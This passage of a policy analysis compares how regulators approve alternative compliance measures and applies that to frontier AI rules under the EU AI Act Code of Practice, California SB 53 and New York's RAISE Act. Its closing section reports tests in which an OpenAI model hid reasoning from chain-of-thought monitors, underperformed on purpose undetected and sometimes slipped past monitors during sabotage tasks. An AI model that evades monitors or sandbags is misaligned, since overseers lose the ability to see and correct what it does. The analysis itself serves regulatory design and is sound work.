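By that reasoning, the FTC interpreted its rule when it told AgeCheq that a signed form was already on the list. LEED Interpretation 10454 looks much more like rulemaking because it introduced a 5% improvement threshold. The Green Building Council is private and doesn't have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, but its members could fairly ask who had agreed to that threshold.

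Two recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced what an agency gains by calling its decision an interpretation. In Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), a Vietnam veteran disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs had read the word "relevant" in its own rule on old benefit claims. Courts had long deferred to agencies on the meaning of their own regulations. The Supreme Court kept this practice but limited it to cases where:

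- the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation;
- the agency's reading is reasonable;
- the reading is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its fair and considered judgement.

An SEC staff letter would probably fail the last condition, because the staff don't speak for the commissioners. An FTC letter that the commissioners adopted by vote, with reasons, would have a much better chance. Phrases such as "acceptable to the Administrator" clearly give the decision to the FAA, so a court would mainly ask whether the FAA had decided reasonably.

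In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to the agency's view, and Congress can still leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

This affects how much discretion an agency has to approve or prohibit measures. Judge Wilkins's argument in *Mexichem* would no longer be enough, because it rested on the ambiguity of "replace". The EPA's practice of accepting slightly riskier substitutes may also be open to legal challenge. A court would now decide for itself what section 612 requires, though the EPA's long-held position might persuade it.

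### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

Companies may treat a document as binding even when lawyers agree that it isn't. Critics of US agencies have complained about this for years. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, tested the complaint in a study for ACUS in 2016 and 2017, interviewing 135 people in eight areas of regulation, including current and former officials, industry lawyers, executives and people from non-governmental organisations. As Parrillo (2018) told a congressional committee, the study focused on guidance that is supposed to leave both the agency and the public free to depart from it.

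*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) found that complaints about guidance being binding in practice were often justified, and traces much of the pressure to follow it to the way regulation works. A company that needs an agency's permission to sell something will do what the guidance suggests, because arguing takes time. A company that the same officials inspect repeatedly wants them to think well of it. Others fear an enforcement case that would be too expensive or damaging to risk. Companies also employ compliance staff, who tend to favour following guidance.

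Officials have their own reasons for applying guidance rigidly. If they let one company depart from it, competitors may complain of unequal treatment, and each request takes staff time to assess. Parrillo found that bad faith was not the main cause of this rigidity.

Interviews suit this subject because people can explain motives that no public record would show. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, praised the method as a good fit for such informal material. But the researcher chose the 135 people interviewed, so their accounts can't show how common the pressure is across all agencies, and some of them had an interest in describing it as severe.

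The study helps explain several of the cases. An aircraft maker needs a certificate, so the FAA's list of likely special conditions has more force than its legal status suggests. Some consent companies seek the FTC's approval although they don't need it. A body that publishes one approved measure may unintentionally discourage others, because companies find it safer to copy it than to propose something better.

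### Does relief from rules get too little scrutiny?

Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, argue that US law subjects agencies to close scrutiny when they impose duties and much less when they lift them. They call any decision that lifts or limits a duty an "unrule", which can be an exception written into a rule or a later decision for one applicant, such as a waiver or a no-action letter. They counted words in federal law and found about one that relieves people of duties for every five or six that impose them.

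They also drew random samples of 75 provisions from the U.S. Code and 75 from the Code of Federal Regulations, all of which let agencies grant relief to individual businesses. Only 15% of the U.S. Code provisions and 20% of the regulatory provisions contained anything like a requirement to disclose information about the relief. The researchers found a list of recipients for 20% and 16%, respectively. For more than half of the provisions, they found nothing online about the relief.

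They explain this partly by incentives. An agency that wants to enforce a rule has to publish it, because courts won't enforce a secret one, whereas relief works just as well if nobody hears about it. The people who lose from relief are also less likely to sue. A waiver may be worth millions to one company, while the harm to each member of the public is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, even for those who find out. And when an agency declines to enforce a rule in an individual case, courts presume they can't review the decision.

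One example from Coglianese and colleagues is an equivalence test. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets a device skip full review if it is "substantially equivalent" to one the agency has already approved. Only 1% of devices reach the market through full review, according to a 2011 report they cite. They also cite a figure that 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009 involved products approved through the equivalence route. The 70% figure means little unless we know what share of all high-risk devices took that route, since a route used by more devices will lead to more recalls even if those devices are equally safe. The 1% figure is more informative because it shows that an exception can almost entirely replace the rule.

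Unlike most unrules, an approved alternative leaves the duty in place, so an inspector can still ask whether the new lock is as good as the old ones. This answers the criticism only to the extent that the equivalence test is strict. If officials may approve anything "acceptable", an approval can work as a waiver, because they can lower the level of protection without saying so.

*Unrules* also acknowledges a case for relief itself. Rules are generalisations, and some people they cover don't fit the assumptions behind them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits transmission power to prevent interference, but it let Google run a radar sensor at higher power than its rules normally allowed after determining that the risk of interference was minimal. The sensor would also help people with impaired movement or speech to control a phone by gesture. Refusing would have enforced the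 limit without serving its purpose. Rigid enforcement against people who can't comply may also reduce public support for a rule.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because critics object mostly to secrecy and defenders point to results. The FCC puts waiver requests, comments and decisions in a searchable public database, although no law requires it to. Coglianese and colleagues suggest these records may be one reason courts seem to review its waivers more often. The FTC's consent approvals are similarly transparent. Among the cases here, the criticism applies best to LEED's unpublished project rulings and to FAA issue papers that are still open.

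### Flexibility: what made approvals fast

Public comments caused less delay than one might expect. The FTC took comments on all seven applications and still decided them in a median of 132 days. The EPA took none on the four acceptances in Determination 39, which needed 7 to 16 months. For Case N-939 and all three electric engines, most of the time had passed before the agency published anything, though the companies spent some of that time on their own design work. Agencies may also prepare more carefully because they expect comments, so taking comments probably adds more time than the public stage itself lasts.

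Other features affected speed more. Narrow rulings were quicker, at least by the Green Building Council's own estimates for project rulings and Interpretations. At the NRC, a second approval added months or years, and batching meant that the earliest code cases in each batch waited longest.

Deadlines helped too, but their effect depends on what happens when they pass. If the EPA misses its deadline, the maker may start selling, whereas a consent method stays unapproved if the FTC misses its own. The FTC's approach protects children better if a method is poor, but it is harder on an applicant with a good one.

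### What let errors through

A slow process could fail as well as a fast one if nobody independent checked the decisive step. ASME sent the harmful letter about Hydrolevel's device 17 days after the inquiry. One man with a conflict of interest had written the answer, and nobody independent checked it. The FAA certified the Boeing 787 almost four years after it issued the special conditions for the batteries, and those conditions had gone through public comment. But nobody independent checked the assumption that a failing cell would not set off its neighbours.

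Comparators can also let standards slip gradually. Suppose officials accept any lock that is no more than 3% worse than an approved one, and each maker compares its lock with the most recent approval. After ten approvals, the newest lock could have only

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

of the original's security, although every single decision met the test. The EPA's tolerance for slightly riskier substitutes carries this danger if the comparison always moves to the latest entries. The FTC's decision on Riyo showed a milder form of the problem, because the FTC accepted a weakness that a listed method already had. Comparing every new measure with the same fixed baseline prevents the slide, but the baseline then has to rise as technology improves.

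Errors did more damage where the body couldn't reverse them. Most bodies in the table find it easier to add a measure than to remove one, and the FAA is the main exception. ASME can annul a code case in any supplement, but annulment doesn't replace vessels manufacturers already built.

### Conditions under which the practice worked

These findings may be too favourable because they come from bodies that have approved measures item by item for years and leave out those that tried the practice and quickly gave it up.

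1. **The approving body had clear authority to add measures.** The FTC and the EPA were on firm ground because companies could already use unlisted measures. The NRC was not, and had to abandon its footnote. SEC no-action letters are an exception of a sort. Companies find them useful even though the staff can't change the law, mainly because they trust the staff to keep their word.

2. **Applicants could see how earlier decisions had gone.** Reasoned letters at the FTC and earlier special conditions at the FAA told later applicants what to prepare. Such precedents did little to speed up ZeroAvia's proposal, however.

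3. **Someone other than the applicant had tested the central claim.** Imperium could point to years of use by banks, and the FTC declined to approve Yoti's method before independent results arrived. ASME often relies on test data that the applicant supplies. Its committees include engineers who can judge such data, but they may also include the applicant's competitors.

4. **People with opposing interests could object before the decision, and the decider had no stake in it.** PRIVO's criticism of AgeCheq and the comments on magniX's engines both improved the outcome. Rivals did harm when they held the power to decide, as in the Hydrolevel and steel conduit cases. Openness also achieves nothing if nobody responds, and ZeroAvia's proposal drew no comments.

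5. **The body could withdraw an approval from people who were already using it.** The FAA could ground the 787, but the EPA could not use section 612 against companies that had already switched. Even a prompt correction doesn't always undo the damage, as Hydrolevel found.

6. **Someone had a reason to pay for an approval that others could use.** Boiler makers needed their code cases, so they kept applying. Requests were rarer at the FTC, where approval is optional, although it still brought consent companies publicity. LEED Interpretations dwindled while project teams had to pay for them.

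7. **Late codification did little harm if everyone could already use the measure.** This was true of the FTC's consent methods and of ASME's older code cases. The delay costs more where each approval covers one applicant, as with the FAA's conditions for electric engines.

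## Where frontier AI rules already allow other measures

The European Union's AI Act lets developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, comply by means that no official text lists. Article 53 requires every provider, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market, to document the model, inform the companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the model's training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

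A provider can show in three ways that it meets these duties:

- It can follow a code of practice that the AI Office and a board of national representatives have assessed as adequate. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- It can comply with a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.
- It can show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. This is the open-ended allowance, and it appears in Articles 53(4) and 55(2).

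A harmonised standard gives the provider a legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Code of Practice gives less, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that uses an alternative measure gets no presumption of compliance.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act makes the Commission the decider but specifies very little else. Its only test is whether a measure is "adequate", and it gives no standard for comparison. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, explain how officials would apply the provisions.

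The European Commission (2025) expects a provider that doesn't adhere to the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The provider can do this with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with the Code's. Suppose a provider uses only its own staff to test its model for dangerous abilities, but the Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. The provider would list the lack of outside evaluators as a gap, then argue that its staff are independent enough or that other safeguards make up for the difference.

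This more or less makes the Code the benchmark, although the Commission offered the gap analysis only as an example. It doesn't settle how closely other measures must match those in the Code. The AI Office might want each measure to be as good as its counterpart in the Code, or it might accept a weaker one if the whole package protects equally well. The lock committee faced a similar choice over a lock that resisted crowbars but failed in a power cut.

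The assessment has no deadline, and the provider doesn't have to wait for it before putting its model on the market. The provider may defend its measures later, much as a website may use a consent method that the FTC hasn't approved. But the FTC must answer an applicant within 120 days, and an AI developer has no comparable way to get an early decision. The AI Office does encourage providers to cooperate with it informally while they are training a model, and they may learn a good deal about what it will accept.

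Neither the Act nor the guidelines provide for publishing an assessment or for letting a second company rely on it. The Commission has also promised to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. If the Commission accepted one developer's substitute for outside evaluation, a competitor might never hear about it and would have to make its own case for the same substitute.

A company that builds on a model may lodge a reasoned complaint that the provider has broken the Act, but the guidelines do not provide for outside comment on an alternative before the Commission assesses it.

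### The cost of staying outside the Code

The Commission describes adherence to the Code as a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". Once a company has adopted the Code, the AI Office will concentrate on checking that the company keeps to it. Companies that haven't adopted it may face more requests for information and model access. The AI Office may also count commitments under the Code in a company's favour when setting a fine.

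Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a mitigating factor could save a big developer a lot of money.

Some of this extra scrutiny is unavoidable, because the AI Office has to learn how unfamiliar measures work. But it gives companies a reason to sign the Code whether or not its measures are better than their own. Parrillo found the same kind of pressure to follow non-binding guidance in the United States.

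Meta decided not to sign the Code, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Unless it signs later or a harmonised standard appears, it has to show compliance by alternative means for any model the Act covers. A company can also sign only some chapters of the Code, but it then loses the Code's benefits for the others and has to show compliance with those duties another way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

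The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines.

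By early October 2026 it appeared not to have published any decision accepting or refusing alternative means. Two months is a short time, and an acceptance might never become public, because the AI Office could find a developer's gap analysis convincing and do nothing. The developer would then be in much the same position as a company with an SEC no-action letter, but might have nothing in writing. A refusal would be easier to notice if it ended in a recall or a fine, though the Commission expects to talk to the provider before taking either step.

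Harmonised standards would give providers more certainty. The European Commission calls the Code a temporary tool until such standards exist, and in July 2025 it described them as still to come. Roberts and Ziosi reported that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. At that pace, a European standard begun when the guidelines came out would be ready between January 2027 and July 2028. If the standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission may write its own "common specifications".

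In the meantime, the AI Office may take existing technical standards into account when it assesses a provider's compliance, and signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics.

### Unlisted measures in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divided it into ten commitments, most of them made up of numbered "Measures". Several provisions allow things that the text doesn't list.

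| Provision | What a signatory may use | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1 | Criteria other than measurable risk tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Tiers are "not suitable", and the risk is not one of four that the Code names |
| Measure 5.1 | "Other emerging safety mitigations" | "Appropriate", and robust enough against attempts to defeat them |
| Measure 6.2 | "Alternative security mitigations" | They "achieve the respective mitigation objectives" |
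| Measure 8.1 | Its own way of dividing responsibility for risk among its staff and boards | Clear responsibilities at every level; the Code's model arrangement earns a presumption |
| Measure 10.1 | A "more innovative process or measure" | A justification that the AI Office can ask to see |
| Recital (f) | "Alternative means" that are more efficient | "Equal or superior safety or security outcomes" |

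In every row, the signatory makes the first judgement. The AI Office learns about it from a report or by asking, and none of these provisions requires the Office's approval.

The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 4.1 is least flexible for these risks, because a signatory must define risk tiers for all of them.

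Measure 5.1 gives examples of safety mitigations rather than a fixed list. The examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it in stages. A signatory may choose any of these, or something else, if the result is appropriate.

Measure 6.2 most resembles the lock rule. An appendix lists 25 security objectives and ways to achieve each one. One objective is to stop unauthorised people from accessing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while the developer stores or moves them. The listed method includes strong encryption, with the keys kept on a particular type of security chip. A developer that kept its keys in other secure hardware would have to explain in its report on the model how this achieved the same objective.

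An alternative measure is judged here against the objective rather than the listed method, so a developer needn't show that its hardware is as good as the chip. No safeguard stops every thief, and the Code partly defines how much protection is enough by describing a minimum attacker, roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect, but they set that part of the goal themselves.

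The company normally submits the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify releasing the model but need not include the section on substitute security measures, so the AI Office might not see the case for a substitute until three weeks after the release. It should at least have seen a general description earlier in the company's safety framework, which sets out how the company manages these risks.

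### "State of the art" as a moving minimum

The Code's requirements also change without any amendment to its text. Signatories promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models and estimating risks. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

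Suppose researchers find a much better way to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. A signatory that keeps using the old method may soon be breaking its promise, even though nobody has amended the Code. In the lock example, the rule would require one of the best locks now available, so an old lock could stop qualifying once better ones appeared.

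This approach avoids the trouble that the EPA had when it tied water coolers to one edition of a standard, but it is much less predictable. The Code names nobody to announce that a technique has joined the state of the art, and developers may honestly disagree about a method that one laboratory has published and nobody has replicated. "Best practice" also depends on what a small group of competing companies accept, and they could keep it low by all adopting new methods slowly. The wider definition of the state of the art limits this problem because it counts research done outside those companies.

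A signatory may sometimes use a less advanced method, but only if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with that method. This test is stricter than the one for an innovative alternative, which only has to match the usual outcome at lower cost.

Under recital (f), such an alternative deserves "consideration for wider adoption". But under the chapter, nobody is responsible for considering it, and there is no list where it could appear. Another developer might learn of it from the summaries that signatories sometimes have to publish, but signatories may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would make a safeguard easier to defeat.

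The chapter sets out no procedure for amending its text either. The AI Office's guidance can still change what the chapter means in practice, since signatories agreed to interpret it in line with that guidance. Signatories must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and update them where necessary.

### Models similar to ones already assessed

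A signatory can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. Samwald and colleagues set out an equivalence test for this, which the signatory applies separately to each systemic risk:

1. The signatory picks a reference model. Either the model was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report.
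2. It checks that it knows enough about the reference model and has no other reason to think the risks unacceptable.
3. It looks for ways in which the new model could cause harm that differ materially from those of the reference model, and must foresee none.
4. It runs quick benchmarks on both models. The new model must score no higher on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
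5. It confirms that no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could materially raise the risk.

If a model passes for a given risk, its maker doesn't have to get an independent outside evaluation for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the maker can also skip the usual six-monthly update to its report.

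Because of step 4, a developer can't use this shortcut for a new flagship model that is substantially more capable than its predecessors. The shortcut suits smaller, cheaper or lightly modified versions of a model, where a complete new assessment would probably reveal little.

The weak point is the reference model, because the AI Office must have received the report on it but need not have agreed with it. A model that was already on sale when the chapter was published needs no such report.

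Safety could also decline over a chain of comparisons, as it could with locks that are each 3% worse than the last. A strict reading of the Code seems to prevent this. A model that skipped outside evaluation has arguably not completed the full assessment, so it could not serve as the reference for the next model, and each new model would have to match the original. This isn't explicit in the text, and a developer might read it differently.

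Developers can rarely use a competitor's model as a reference, because they need its parameters and all the other information that a full assessment would require. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The benefit can therefore be withdrawn, although the newer model may stay on the market in the meantime.

### California and New York: developers choose their own measures

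The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, mitigations, outside assessment and security. The bill lists no safety measures, so there is no list to amend when a developer wants to use a new one.

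A developer that promised human review of suspicious conversations could therefore replace the reviewers with software. If the change was material, it would have to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer broke its framework or made a materially misleading statement about it. But the statute sets no minimum for how well a mitigation must work, so openly adopting a weaker one would apparently not break the law by itself.

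The same statute does have a well-designed equivalence clause for incident reports. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Office may adopt a regulation designating federal reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Any developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rules also violates California law. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer meet that standard.

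This clause provides a point of comparison, a public decision, a right for everyone to rely on that decision and a duty to withdraw it. The EU's provision has none of these. But the clause covers only incident reporting, and only federal laws, regulations and guidance can qualify, so a developer can't use it to propose its own method.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So New York developers will also choose their own measures and describe them to the public.

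New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office might use this power to explain what a satisfactory framework contains, but that would be general rulemaking rather than an approval limited to a specific item.

### California's 2026 laws on auditors

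California enacted two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about the people who check AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment of AI safety risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

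The agency will approve auditors rather than safety measures. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not constitute a state endorsement of any AI system or require developers to hire an approved auditor. But auditors applying for approval must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A new testing method could therefore gain some official standing through the auditor that uses it, and the auditor can report later changes in its annual update.

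An audit may also help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer with an unusual safeguard could show that an auditor had examined it, but a judge or jury could still find the safeguard inadequate. The agency identifies standards with the help of working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If those standards made no room for unlisted measures, the developer would have less evidence to present.

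The other law, AB 1405, requires auditors who assess AI controls required by state law to register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text. Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. They report whether a company has followed its own safety protocols and may describe measures that would reasonably address any deficiency they find.

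Such a description is advice to one client, so it doesn't bind the state or make the measure acceptable for other companies. An auditor who had designed a safeguard for a developer could not audit it afterwards, since the law bars auditors from evaluating their own work. That rule addresses part of the problem in the Hydrolevel affair, where Hardin answered an inquiry he had helped write.

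## Whether item-by-item approval suits frontier AI safety standards

A standard for frontier AI could list safeguards and let a public body approve others one at a time, much as the FTC approves ways to obtain parental consent. No law does quite this yet. The EU comes closest by allowing unlisted safeguards, but it lets a developer release its model first and defend the safeguard afterwards.

### The case in favour

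AI safety techniques change quickly enough to make a fixed list awkward. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. By 2024, some research suggested that intervening on the patterns inside a model that represent harmful behaviour might work better. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that standards bodies should set objectives, such as a required level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), rather than name the practices developers must use against misuse.

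Taken literally, this is an argument against having any list. A list that also leaves room for other safeguards is a compromise. A developer that wants certainty can use a listed safeguard, and one with a better idea can ask for approval without waiting for a new edition. That wait could be long, since ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*).

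Kaplow's reasoning also points towards deciding case by case, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that having so few companies would make reviews less expensive for the regulator and probably faster and more thorough. Unlike many makers of children's apps, these companies can also afford to prepare applications and can tolerate some legal uncertainty.

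Officials know less about frontier AI than its developers do. Schuett and colleagues think officials are therefore better at judging a practice that a company submits than at writing detailed rules. That is probably true, but judging is hard too, as the FAA's review of the 787's batteries showed. Nuclear regulators also began with an advantage that AI regulators lack, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first.

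Regulators could also use approvals to develop later rules. Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles and close oversight at first, with more specific rules as good practices emerge. A series of reasoned approvals would show which safeguards had held up in use, and the regulator could then codify them, as the FTC did with two consent methods. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a proposal to turn safety arguments about AI systems into fixed standards, because such arguments depend on their context and have to change with the system. A filter that works on one model may fail on the next, so it would probably be safer to codify the test that a filter passed than the filter itself.

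### Safety cases, from proposal to company practice

An applicant needs some way to set out why its safeguard is good enough. Buhl and colleagues recommend the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It has four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary model:

- The objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million a year that the model will cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
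- The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries.
- The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.
- The scope is one model, which people can use only through the developer's own servers.

The reviewer of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

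An item-limited approval covers one measure, but it can be used in a safety case for a whole system if it supports one step in the developer's wider argument.

Both 2024 papers were proposals. Schuett and colleagues also wanted regulators and outside parties to watch developers closely, and suggested that some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices. The EU and California have since let developers choose many of their own measures, with less supervision than Schuett and colleagues proposed.

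Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta had by 2025 with international standards on risk management. The frameworks were more agile than the standards and dealt more directly with frontier risks. But the companies seldom explained why they had set a danger threshold at a particular level, or what a test result implied about the likelihood and severity of harm. An approval body could refuse applications that left out these explanations.

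Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, reviewed research on AI safety cases published since 2024. They complain that it concentrates on the decision to release a model. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout, and test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made.

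OpenAI has since moved in the direction these engineers favour. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The reviewers OpenAI names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so this is still self-regulation.

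### What to compare a new safeguard with

An equivalence test works best when the listed measure has a known failure record. Steel vessels have one, because engineers have watched them fail for well over a century. The aviation industry limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, as Ziosi and colleagues note, whereas AI companies mostly define their thresholds by describing a catastrophe to avoid. If nobody knows how often a listed safeguard fails, approving a new one as "equally safe" may mean very little.

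A committee can still compare two safeguards without knowing how often either fails in actual use. It can run both on the same model against the same attacks and count how often each fails. The FAA had no service record to rely on when it wrote magniX's conditions. But a comparison shows only whether a new safeguard performs as well as the listed one, so if the listed filter is poor, an equally poor one will pass. The committee therefore also needs to set a minimum level of performance.

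Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect each other. The same objection applies to approving safeguards one at a time. Two filters might each pass a test but fail on the same inputs, so a developer that used both would be less protected than one would expect from the two approvals.

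The best approach is to test the new safeguard together with the developer's other safeguards, and to make the approval depend on the developer keeping them. This would slow the review, narrow the approval, and make it less useful to other developers, who may use a different combination of safeguards.

### Reviews that outlast a model's lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single measure of language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the finding in July. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* added that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

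The table converts the review times from earlier cases into seven-week leads.

| Process | Time taken | Seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| LEED Interpretation | 3–6 months | 2–4 |
| FTC decision on a consent method | 132 days (median) | 3 |
| EPA unrestricted acceptance | 7–16 months | 4–10 |
| ASME code case | About a year | 7 |
| NRC acceptance of Case N-939 | 15 months | 9 |
| FAA special conditions for electric engines | 22–49 months | 14–30 |
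| ISO's interval between reviews of a standard | 5 years | 37 |

None of these processes would finish within one typical lead. But the comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model is still useful after another company's model overtakes it, and a safeguard can serve several models in turn. How often a single developer replaces its own models matters more. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in between. That is four new models in the 259 days after GPT-5, or about one every nine weeks.

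Suppose OpenAI had applied for approval of a safeguard on the day it released GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025, and the decision had taken 132 days. The decision would have come on 25 March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If five developers each released models at this pace and needed a new decision for every model, the approving body would have to make about 28 decisions a year on each kind of safeguard. Having only a few developers to deal with would therefore reduce the body's workload less than it first seems.

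A body could avoid most of those decisions by approving a method once and requiring the developer to repeat a fixed set of tests on each new model. Reviewers would step in only if the results got worse or the model's design changed significantly. The developer could keep using the listed safeguard during the review. Delay does the most harm when the listed safeguard has stopped working on new models, so a body could review those cases first.

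Developers could also delay releases until reviews are finished. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new safety requirements had slowed its releases and that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a rule that applied to all developers would make waiting easier.

### When a new model undermines an old approval

An approved lock or alloy stays much the same, but an approved safeguard for an AI model can stop working because the model has changed, even if the safeguard has not.

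Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can use software to check this text for signs that the model plans to deceive its users or break a rule. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

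Suppose a regulator had approved this kind of monitoring as a substitute for a listed safeguard, based on tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had then used the same monitor on Astra, the written approval would still have described the monitor accurately, but the tests would not have shown that it worked on Astra.

A regulator might reasonably have kept the approval for a short time, required a second safeguard and ordered new tests, rather than withdrawing the approval at once. The findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and the company found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside text that looked unrelated. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model beyond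 reading its chain of thought.

An expiry date on the approval would help only if it happened to fall before the new model's release. A better approval would name the property it depends on, here how much of a model's misbehaviour shows up in its written reasoning, and would end if that property fell below a stated level.

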